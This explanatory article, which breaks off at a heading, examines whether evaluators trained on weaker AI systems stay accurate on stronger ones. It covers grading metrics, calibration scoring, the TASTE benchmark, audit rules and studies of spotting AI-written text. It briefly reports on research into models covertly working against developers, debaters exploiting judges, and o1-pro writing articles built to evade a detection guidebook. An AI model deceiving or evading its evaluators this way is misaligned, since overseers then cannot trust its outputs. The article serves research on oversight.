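# Whether evaluators' experience carries over from weaker to more capable AI systems

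## What does it mean for an evaluator's experience to carry over?

An evaluator is a person, team or AI model that judges an AI system's outputs or abilities. Evaluators learn on the systems available at the time. Developers then replace those systems with more capable ones, often within months, and evaluators keep the habits and expectations they formed on the old ones. Their experience carries over, or transfers, to the extent that judgement learned on one set of systems stays accurate on another. A system is "weaker" or "stronger" only relative to a stated set of tasks, since one model can be better than another at mathematics and worse at something else.

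On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Evaluators' findings can lead a developer to make a system refuse certain tasks, to disclose bad behaviour or to postpone a release, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If evaluators misread a new system because they are still thinking of the old one, their mistake affects those decisions.

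### Who evaluates, and what they decide

Graders judge individual pieces of work, deciding whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. In *GDPval* (2025), for example, graders compare models' work on real professional tasks with that of industry experts. Developers also use people's preferences between outputs to train models, so the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, treats systematic error by these raters as an open problem.

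Testers, often called red teamers, choose what to try on a system and decide whether its output is a risk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI picks outside testers to suit the system. It gave priority to experience in natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, while experience with misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

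Auditors judge the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously checks whether the company's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations show how varied outside assessment can be (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

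AI judges are models that grade work at scale. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used one to compare AI work with an expert's on GDPval tasks, with the identities hidden. As a check, three different AI judges marked the same material, and any two of them gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Each pair therefore disagreed on roughly a quarter of cases, and agreement on the rest doesn't prove that they were right. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. That is sensible, but if the humans learned to evaluate on weaker systems, any errors in judgement that result from that experience will also affect the validation.

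### What experience might supply

An evaluator's experience can include knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how models fail, skill in running tests, and a sense of how far to trust a system. A chemist who has never used a chatbot knows the subject well but has little of the other three. There is no reason to expect all four to carry over equally well to a different system.

Knowledge of the subject seems the most likely to carry over, since toxicology doesn't change when a developer releases a new model. But the same knowledge may not be enough to judge a more capable model. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the limits of red teaming, because as models reason better in sophisticated domains, people need to know more to judge correctly how risky an output is. A good student might catch the errors in an early model's laboratory protocol, while a later model's protocol needs a specialist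 to check it.

Knowledge of how models fail is much more tied to particular systems. Someone who has read thousands of answers learns which errors are common, perhaps invented references or arithmetic mistakes. A newer system may make different errors instead. When testers tried the speech features of GPT-4o, they found that the model would sometimes produce speech in the user's own voice without anyone intending it. Nobody could have learned to look for that by reading the output of a text-only model. Old knowledge can also do harm, because an evaluator who checks the familiar weak spots and finds no errors there may approve the answer with more confidence than a novice would.

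Much of the skill in running tests is general, such as deciding what a test should measure, using enough test items, and recording what changed between runs. That ought to carry over. Skill in elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools or further training, is less certain to carry over. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. A tester who reuses prompts that worked well on last year's model could therefore underrate this year's. Safety testing has the same problem. More robust models may take more effort to "jailbreak", meaning to get around their safeguards, so a tester whose old methods all fail has learned that those methods don't work on the new model, but perhaps not much about how strong its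 safeguards are.

Evaluators also develop a sense of how far to trust a system, which is a running estimate of that one system's reliability. Applied to a different system, it can be wrong in either direction. People who got bad answers from an early model may reject good answers from its successor, and people whose current model has been right for months may accept a bad answer from the next one. Formal findings have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop holding. An individual's intuition has no such conditions attached. They also note that the most capable systems are, other things equal, the least well understood, because they are new. An evaluator's sense of trust therefore has the least evidence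 behind it for these systems, which are the ones where people most want to rely on it.

### Where the question came from

Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, raised the problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), before there were strong language models to test it on. They were interested in debate, a proposed way of training AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The hope was that judges could follow and check arguments they could never have come up with themselves. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let a weaker evaluator judge a stronger system.

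Whether debate works depends on the judges, but the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a real debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed running the experiments with human debaters. This creates a transfer problem, because a judge who does well with human debaters may do badly with AI ones. They listed this problem among their reasons to worry and called the needed generalisation "a hard ask".

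One of their seven research questions was whether judging ability carries over from one domain to another. If it doesn't, they argued, there is little reason to be confident that it carries over to "new questions and arguments arising from highly capable AI debaters". They distinguished judging ability from knowledge. Expertise often fails to carry over between domains, but skill at weighing arguments might still carry over.

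Irving and Askell's main source of hope was forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, and brief training in probability still helped forecasters a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped that "superjudges" might likewise be found or trained. The analogy is encouraging about people but weaker about the task, because debaters trained to win adapt to the judge, while world events do not adapt to the forecaster. Irving and Askell recognized that a fixed judge has to be assessed by how well he performs against debaters who have learned either to help or to exploit him. They also expected advanced systems to produce plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to see, without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human verdicts may learn no standard of truth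 apart from what people approve.

As a fallback, they suggested that a finding such as "this debate format beats that one" has a better chance of holding for future systems than "this format gets judges to the truth 90% of the time." Similarly, a ranking of evaluators might still hold for a new model even if all their scores fall.

The question is still open. UK AISI says Irving and Askell inspired a list of problems in its current agenda. In these problems, the model is assumed to know more about the task than its human raters do.

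### A crossed design

Suppose a company switches to a stronger model and its graders get worse at judging the output. They may lack experience with the new model, or its work may be harder for anyone to judge. Comparing the same graders' performance before and after the switch cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A crossed experiment can. Train one group of evaluators on the output of weak systems and a comparable group on the output of strong systems, then test both groups on both kinds of output. That gives four scores. Write A(weak, strong) for the score of evaluators who learned on weak systems and are now judging strong output, and so on for the other three. Two differences matter most:

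- drop from weak to strong = A(weak, weak) − A(weak, strong)
- gain from retraining = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

The drop is what a company would see if it kept its old evaluators. The gain is how much better it would do on the new output with evaluators who had learned on strong systems. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to AI judges in mathematics. It calls the gain RefreshAdvantage. Its FutureProof measure is the drop with its sign reversed, so a negative value means the judge got worse.

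Here is a made-up example, with percentages of correct verdicts:

| Evaluators learned on | Tested on weak output | Tested on strong output |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | 85% | 70% |
| Strong systems | see below | 76% |

The drop is 85 − 70 = 15 points. Retraining recovers 76 − 70 = 6 of those points, which is the part caused by missing experience. The other 85 − 76 = 9 points remain lost even when the evaluators have the right experience. In this invented case, a company that gave its graders practice on the new model would recover less than half of what it had lost. It would need something else to recover the rest, such as better tools or graders who know more.

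This arithmetic comes from research on how well language models handle text unlike their training data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, split the observed drop in the same way. In their hypothetical example, a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on another kind. A model trained on that other kind would have scored only 80, so 10 of the 15 points are lost because the text is harder and 5 because the first model was trained on a different kind. They measured more than 14,000 such shifts and found that harder target text could often explain a large drop. Sometimes a model trained on a different kind of text beat the one trained on the target. An evaluator's gain from retraining could likewise be negative, for instance if strong systems' errors are so well hidden that people learn little from studying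 them.

Filling the empty cell in the table would help explain the 6-point gap on strong output. If the evaluators who learned on strong systems scored 91% on weak output, they would be 6 points ahead on both kinds of material, most likely because they were better evaluators overall or had better training. If they scored 85% or less on weak output, the gap would look like a real effect of knowing strong systems.

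The 9 points measure only how much harder strong output is for evaluators of this kind with this much practice. Evaluators with five times the practice might lose fewer points. All of this also assumes that a score means the same thing on weak and strong output, and whether it does depends on the measure.

The design is awkward to run on people because those who know the strongest systems have usually worked with weaker ones first and can't unlearn that experience. With AI judges, an experimenter can train identical copies of one model on different material, which is largely why the cleanest evidence comes from them.

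### New questions and new answers

"Strong output" still combines two things. Singh and colleagues treat what a judge sees as a question plus the answers to it, and either part can change. The questions can move to a new subject or get harder, say from school mathematics to olympiad problems. Or the questions can stay the same while a newer model answers them in a different style and makes different mistakes. An evaluator might handle one change but not the other. For example, a grader who knows a set of problems thoroughly may be able to judge any model's attempts at them but struggle with a new set.

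Outside the laboratory, new models and harder questions tend to arrive together. Once the top models all score too high on a test for it to distinguish between them, evaluators have to find harder questions, often just as new models come out. If a grader's accuracy falls at that point, either change could be the cause. Giving the new model the old questions would help separate the two, but it may get nearly all of them right, leaving the grader few errors to find.

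The question testers and auditors face can change entirely, for example when a chatbot becomes an agent that uses tools and works alongside other agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to many agents adds sources of variation in the result.

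## How are the skill and calibration of evaluators measured?

Each of the four scores in a crossed experiment needs a standard, usually a reference answer, which is the verdict that counts as correct. It can come from testing whether a program passes its tests, or from a specialist who labels a chemistry answer right or wrong. When there is no reference answer, experimenters have to measure how well evaluators agree with one another, or with their own earlier verdicts after a week, which is less informative.

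Some common measures barely change when an evaluator gets much worse at judging a new model. Others fall when the model improves, even if the evaluator judges just as well as before. A company that compares its graders before and after switching models can therefore reach the wrong conclusion because of the measure it chose.

### Verdicts with a known answer

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Suppose a grader checks 100 answers from an old model, 50 of which are wrong. She flags 45 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 of the right ones. She has judged 45 wrong answers and 45 right ones correctly, so her accuracy is 90%.

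The company then switches to a better model, which gets only 10 answers in 100 wrong. She flags 4 of those 10, and again 5 of the right answers. Her accuracy is now (4 + 85) ÷ 100 = 89%, almost the same as before, although she catches only four errors in ten, down from nine. A grader who approved every answer without reading it would be 90% accurate on the new model, slightly better than she is.

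It helps to score the two kinds of answer separately. Here a "positive" is a wrong answer, so:

- true positive rate = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers
- false positive rate = right answers flagged ÷ all right answers
- Youden index = true positive rate − false positive rate

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 90% | 4/10 = 40% |
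| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 5/90 = 5.6% |
| Youden index | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the index for medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one who flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random. The index doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers in the sample, so it more fairly compares evaluators' skill on a weak model that errs often with their skill on a strong one that errs rarely.

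This measure treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a strange assumption when the grader has missed a sign that a model can help build a weapon. It also doesn't separate skill from strictness. The grader flags a smaller share of right answers than before, so perhaps she has become more lenient. An experimenter can check by asking her to rate how suspicious she is of each answer, then comparing the share of errors she catches on the two models at the same false positive rate.

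Ten wrong answers is also a very small sample. She caught four of them, so the 95% confidence interval for her true positive rate runs from about 17% to 69%. To find 50 wrong answers from the new model, as she had from the old one, the experimenter would need about 500 answers. The better the model, the more answers it takes to find out whether people can catch its mistakes. An experimenter who collects enough answers can also use the two rates to correct any success rate that a fallible judge has reported.

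### Agreement

Reference answers are expensive, so many projects give the same work to two or more graders and report how often they agree. Suppose a second grader checks the same 100 answers from the new model. She learned to grade on the same older model as the first grader, and she catches the same 4 errors and misses the same 6. Each grader also flags 5 correct answers, 3 of which are the same. They both flag 7 answers, both approve 89, and differ on 4, so they agree 96% of the time.

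Some of that is luck. When nearly every answer gets approved, two people who never read anything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader flags 9 answers in 100, and their verdicts agree on 0.96 of the answers. By chance they would agree on 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) = 0.76. That is good by the usual rules of thumb, but six of the model's ten errors got past both graders.

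Adding more graders wouldn't help if they had the same blind spot. People who all learned on the same older models are quite likely to share blind spots, so high agreement is poor evidence that their experience has carried over. Low agreement is more informative, because when two graders give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong.

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of evaluators, allows missing verdicts, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For these two graders, alpha is 1 − 0.04/0.165 = 0.76, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

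Both measures can be misleading when the model being graded changes. If the two graders each flagged half of the old model's answers and agreed 96% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.92. If they agreed just as often on the new model but had fewer answers to flag, which raises chance agreement, kappa could drop to 0.76. Someone tracking kappa across releases might then mistake an improvement in the model for a decline in the graders.

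### Confidence

Evaluators also differ in confidence calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Calibration matters in practice because a company with few specialists will probably send them only the cases its ordinary graders feel unsure about.

To measure it, an experimenter asks for a probability with each verdict, groups the verdicts by that probability, and counts how many in each group were correct. Here is an invented calibration table for 100 verdicts:

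| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

This grader is overconfident. Her average stated confidence is 76%, and she is right 63% of the time.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, summarizes the whole table in one number. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. A correct verdict at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the top row adds up to 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.5. The other rows add 7.5 and 5, for a total of 25. Dividing by the 100 verdicts gives a Brier score of 0.25.

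She would have got the same score by saying "50%" every time. Her verdicts are informative, but her overconfidence cancelled out their benefit to her score. If she had said 70%, 60% and 50% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%, the same verdicts would have scored 0.227. The fix is simple, but she can learn that her "90%" means 70% only from a record of her verdicts on this model. If her "90%" meant 90% on the old model, she will see nothing to fix in her old record.

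A forecast without a probability can't be scored this way. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but gave no probability. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the institute had given its prediction a 90% chance of being right, its penalty would have been 0.81; at 60%, it would have been 0.36. Even with a probability, one miss couldn't show poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten of her 90% forecasts. It takes dozens of forecasts to check whether a forecaster's errors match her probabilities.

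### When nobody knows the right answer

Some of the most important judgements, such as how much a model would help someone who wanted to make a pathogen, have no reference answer when they are made. Risk analysts in other fields have had the same problem for decades, for example when estimating how often a type of valve will fail in a reactor that has not been built.

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he developed for this kind of risk analysis, tests experts by mixing in seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the range into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time if the expert is well calibrated.

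Suppose there are ten seed questions. For one expert the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four intervals. For another they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten true values lie outside the ranges that she thought were 90% safe. Cooke measures the gap between the observed shares s and the expected shares p as

I = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

and then asks how likely a gap at least that large would be if the expert were well calibrated. With N seed questions, 2 × N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The first expert's gap is 0.044, which gives a probability of about 0.83. The second expert's gap is 0.75, and the probability is about 0.002.

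Those probabilities are the experts' calibration scores. Scoring on calibration alone would reward an expert who gave uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight in the pooled answer, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. In the example, even if the second expert's information score were three times the first's, her weight would be less than a hundredth of the first expert's.

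The method would suit AI evaluation well, but doing well on seed questions is a reason for trust only if they require the same skill as the real ones. Seed questions about last year's models are convenient because their answers are already known, but they may reward exactly the knowledge that has gone out of date. An evaluator who did well on them could earn a high weight and pull the panel's estimate for a new model in the wrong direction. Better seed questions would cover facts about the new model that somebody has measured and the panel hasn't seen. Audits with planted behaviours apply the same idea to testers.

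The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index needs no known answers at all. David Weiss and James Shanteau built it on an older idea of the statistician William Cochran's. A good judge should give different ratings to different things and the same rating to the same thing, so:

index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a judge's ratings of different items, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same item. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency. Suppose a grader rates three reports 2, 5 and 8 out of ten, and a few weeks later, having forgotten them, rates them 3, 5 and 7. Her discrimination is 12.5 and her inconsistency is 0.33 (both calculated as mean squares, as in analysis of variance), so her index is 37.5. Another grader rates the reports 4, 5 and 6, and then 5, 4 and 7. Her discrimination is 2.67 and her inconsistency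 is 0.5, so her index is 5.3.

A low index is a bad sign, because a judge who can't reproduce her own ratings can't be very accurate. A high index proves much less, since someone who rated reports purely by their length would discriminate between them sharply and consistently. The index is also ambiguous when a grader moves to a stronger model, which is when it would be most useful. If it falls sharply, she may be unable to see the differences between the new model's reports, or the reports may be about equally good.

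Exam boards have another method, because they need to be fair to candidates who happen to get a harsh marker. They fit a statistical model, often one called a many-facet Rasch model, that estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each rater together. In the simplest version, with only pass and fail,

ln(chance of a pass ÷ chance of a fail) = quality of the work − severity of the rater

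An answer of quality 1 has an 82% chance of passing with a lenient rater of severity −0.5, and a 62% chance with a stricter one of severity 0.5. Severity can also drift. If the stricter rater's severity rises to 1.5 over the year, the same answer has a 38% chance of passing.

People who grade one AI model after another risk drifting in their standards. After months of reading polished answers, a grader may start to find ordinary ones poor. If she then gives this year's model the same average mark as last year's, the model may have improved while her standards rose with it. The usual remedy is to mix some of last year's answers, unlabelled, in with the new ones. If the marks for those old answers have fallen, the grader has become stricter. Without such anchor items, the statistical model can detect when one rater has moved away from the others, but not when all of them have moved together.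 Even with anchor items, it estimates only severity, so it will still attribute the effect of a blind spot shared by all the raters to the quality of the work.

### TASTE: scoring judges against expert opinion

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No test can answer that question, so the researchers needed human labels good enough to compare the models against. The trouble they had getting those labels is at least as interesting as the models' scores.

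They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. After some filtering and some additions by hand, there were 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each, 135 in all. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the new proposals. For each question, four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.

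Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same two proposals agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.06). After discussion, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of the researchers in the other pair 68% of the time.

Across all levels of confidence, agreement with the other pair after discussion was 49%, no better than before. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence preferences, from 59% before discussion to 68% after, and the 68% is based on just 65 comparisons. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by making strong confidence a better predictor of agreement.

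To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in her scores for both after discussion and had rated them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human accuracy on these pairs, they randomly picked one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had read it but hadn't discussed it with the labeller. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score matched the label in 77% of 85 pairs. A stricter check, using only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%, but on just 50 pairs.

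The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though both were among the best models at general agent tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

The models failed partly because they judged by the wrong standard. The instructions asked people not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models were given the same instructions but still focused on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall score of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.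 Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

The experimenters also showed models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, as a kind of second-hand experience. This helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

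The labellers may have been too rushed. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, which is only six minutes and then four minutes per proposal. Recordings of the discussions give this concern some support. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time would surely have fixed some of these, but it would have helped less with the two largest causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

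The comparison between the models' 60% and the researchers' 77% is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models did not. It also covers only pairs where a labeller felt sure of a large difference. A reasoning model can arguably use extra thinking in place of a conversation, and Fable 5 did rise from 48% at low effort to 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve with more effort in both formats tested.

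A deeper problem is that the reference answer is itself an opinion. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labeller and the checking researcher each pick it with probability p, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting that to the 77% agreement rate gives p = 0.87. A flawless judge would then score about 87% on TASTE, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. But the equation has a second solution, p = 0.13, in which researchers are wrong 87% of the time and agree just as often. The agreement rate can't rule this out, so we have to rely on our prior belief that safety researchers are better than that.

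*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgement by experimental results. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to get as far as a human expert. On eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't contradict the results on TASTE, because adjusting experiments as results come in is a different task from choosing between two plans on paper. Baig and colleagues also point out that much safety research concerns future systems, on which nobody can yet run the experiment. Where experiments are possible, scoring by results avoids the risk of rewarding a judge for sharing the experts' mistakes.

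TASTE also doesn't show whether its ten human judges would be better or worse at judging a newer model's proposals, because all 135 proposals came from a single model.

### What evaluators have to prove

The rules about who may evaluate the most advanced models cover expertise and independence but don't require a Youden index or a Brier score.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing down such rules, in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Providers that sign up must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models, but someone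 could meet that description without ever having had their verdicts checked.

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions from outside evaluation. A provider may skip it if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The first exemption almost amounts to a rule that improved models need a fresh evaluation, because a provider would struggle to call a much more capable model similar to the last one. But the same evaluator could qualify to do the new evaluation with the same credentials. The second exemption is more worrying because, if models advance until few outsiders are competent to judge them, more providers will be able to say that they couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

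Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline. The commitments reported so far include no minimum qualification for auditors and no requirement to requalify when a company releases a stronger model, though the companies could add both through their standards meetings.

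In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts wrote biology reports with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Checking such an estimate would require a comparable team to do the same work unaided. The rise might reflect a better model, harsher or more generous graders, or a combination. Regrading a few of the Opus 5.5 reports alongside the new ones would help to separate these explanations. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold as "a function of vibes," though he thinks the company usually reaches good decisions this way.

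As far as is publicly known, neither METR nor UK AISI nor any of the large laboratories makes its human graders requalify when a new generation of models arrives. Official bodies have begun to set time limits on findings. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's simulated network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reported, but this advice did not cover the people who did the analysis.

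## Do people who know earlier models recognise the output of later ones?

Recognising AI writing is a useful test of whether an evaluator's skill carries over, because nobody disputes the right answer. The experimenter knows which articles people wrote and which a language model wrote, and so can test readers who learned on one model with articles from a later one. Here a "positive" is a piece of AI output, so a false positive is human work wrongly called AI.

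### Readers with little experience

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 people on a crowdsourcing site to label stories, local news articles and recipes as human or machine. Each person read five texts, and the machine-written ones came from either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its stronger successor, GPT-3. Readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, no better than guessing. They were equally confident with both models, calling about half of their verdicts "definite".

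Nobody in the experiment read text from both models, so the drop in accuracy shows only that GPT-3's writing was harder for newcomers to spot. But their explanations suggest that many already had ideas about machine writing, and that those ideas were out of date. One said that AI usually has terrible grammar. Another decided that a machine couldn't have written a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written it. Readers mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, and different readers cited the same feature as proof of opposite conclusions. Agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was close to zero.

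Clark and colleagues then tried three quick kinds of training on 1,170 new people, all reading GPT-3. Accuracy was 52% after written instructions, 53% after practice on pairs of texts, and 55% after practice on three single texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation. Only the practice on single texts made a statistically significant difference, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analysed stories, news and recipes separately. The same practice raised the share of "definite" verdicts from about 50% to about 65%, so people's confidence grew more than their accuracy did.

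### Five people who edit and write with AI

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for readers with much more experience than three practice texts provide. The study used 300 English nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Readers labelled every article as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They never learned which articles they had got wrong.

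Nine people read the first batch, in which the AI articles came from GPT-4o. Four of them didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which gives a Youden index of about 0.05. The other five often used models for writing work such as editing. They recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones, for an index of 0.89.

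One of the four poor readers worked in finance and operations and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, so daily use alone doesn't seem to be enough. People may learn to recognise the models' prose by editing it sentence by sentence.

The five good readers then read the other four batches. Each cell below gives the true positive rate in per cent, with the false positive rate in brackets. The majority vote is the verdict of at least three of the five.

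| AI articles from | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Mean | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 92.7 (3.3) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 94.0 (10.0) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 94.7 (4.0) | 100 (0) |
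| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 79.3 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) |
| o1-pro, disguised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 74.0 (7.3) | 100 (0) |

Four of the five readers had never used Claude, and three of those four detected its articles at least as well as GPT-4o's. Reader 2, the exception, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and called 30% of the human-written ones AI. Reader 2 relied more than the others on words that AI overuses, and Claude overuses different words from ChatGPT.

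### A kind of model none of them had met

OpenAI released o1-pro, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, during the experiments. None of the five evaluators had encountered a model with such advanced reasoning, but their majority vote still correctly identified 29 of its 30 articles as AI-generated.

The vote hid one reader's serious failure, though. Reader 3 had recognised 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 16.7% of o1-pro's. The other four averaged 95.0% on o1-pro, slightly better than their 94.2% on GPT-4o. A panel of five can outvote one member who fails, but not three, and a company that relied on a single expert might have hired Reader 3.

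Average confidence fell slightly, from 4.39 on the first batch to 4.21 on o1-pro. The four inexperienced readers had averaged 4.03 while more or less guessing. Nobody could have told from the panel's average that one reader was now missing five articles out of six.

For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to write down the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would deceive a reader who followed it. Reader 3 identified none of these articles as AI-written. The others identified between 86.7% and 100%, although Reader 1 also began to suspect that many human articles were AI-written. Confidence ratings were a better warning this time, since readers gave the lowest possible rating for 15.1% of their verdicts.

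Four people could still recognise articles written to evade their own rules, so they must have known more than they had written down. Russell and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a detector. With the guidebook, it found 80% of the ordinary o1-pro articles, up from 56.7% without the guidebook, but only 3.3% of those written to evade the rules.

### Which clues lasted

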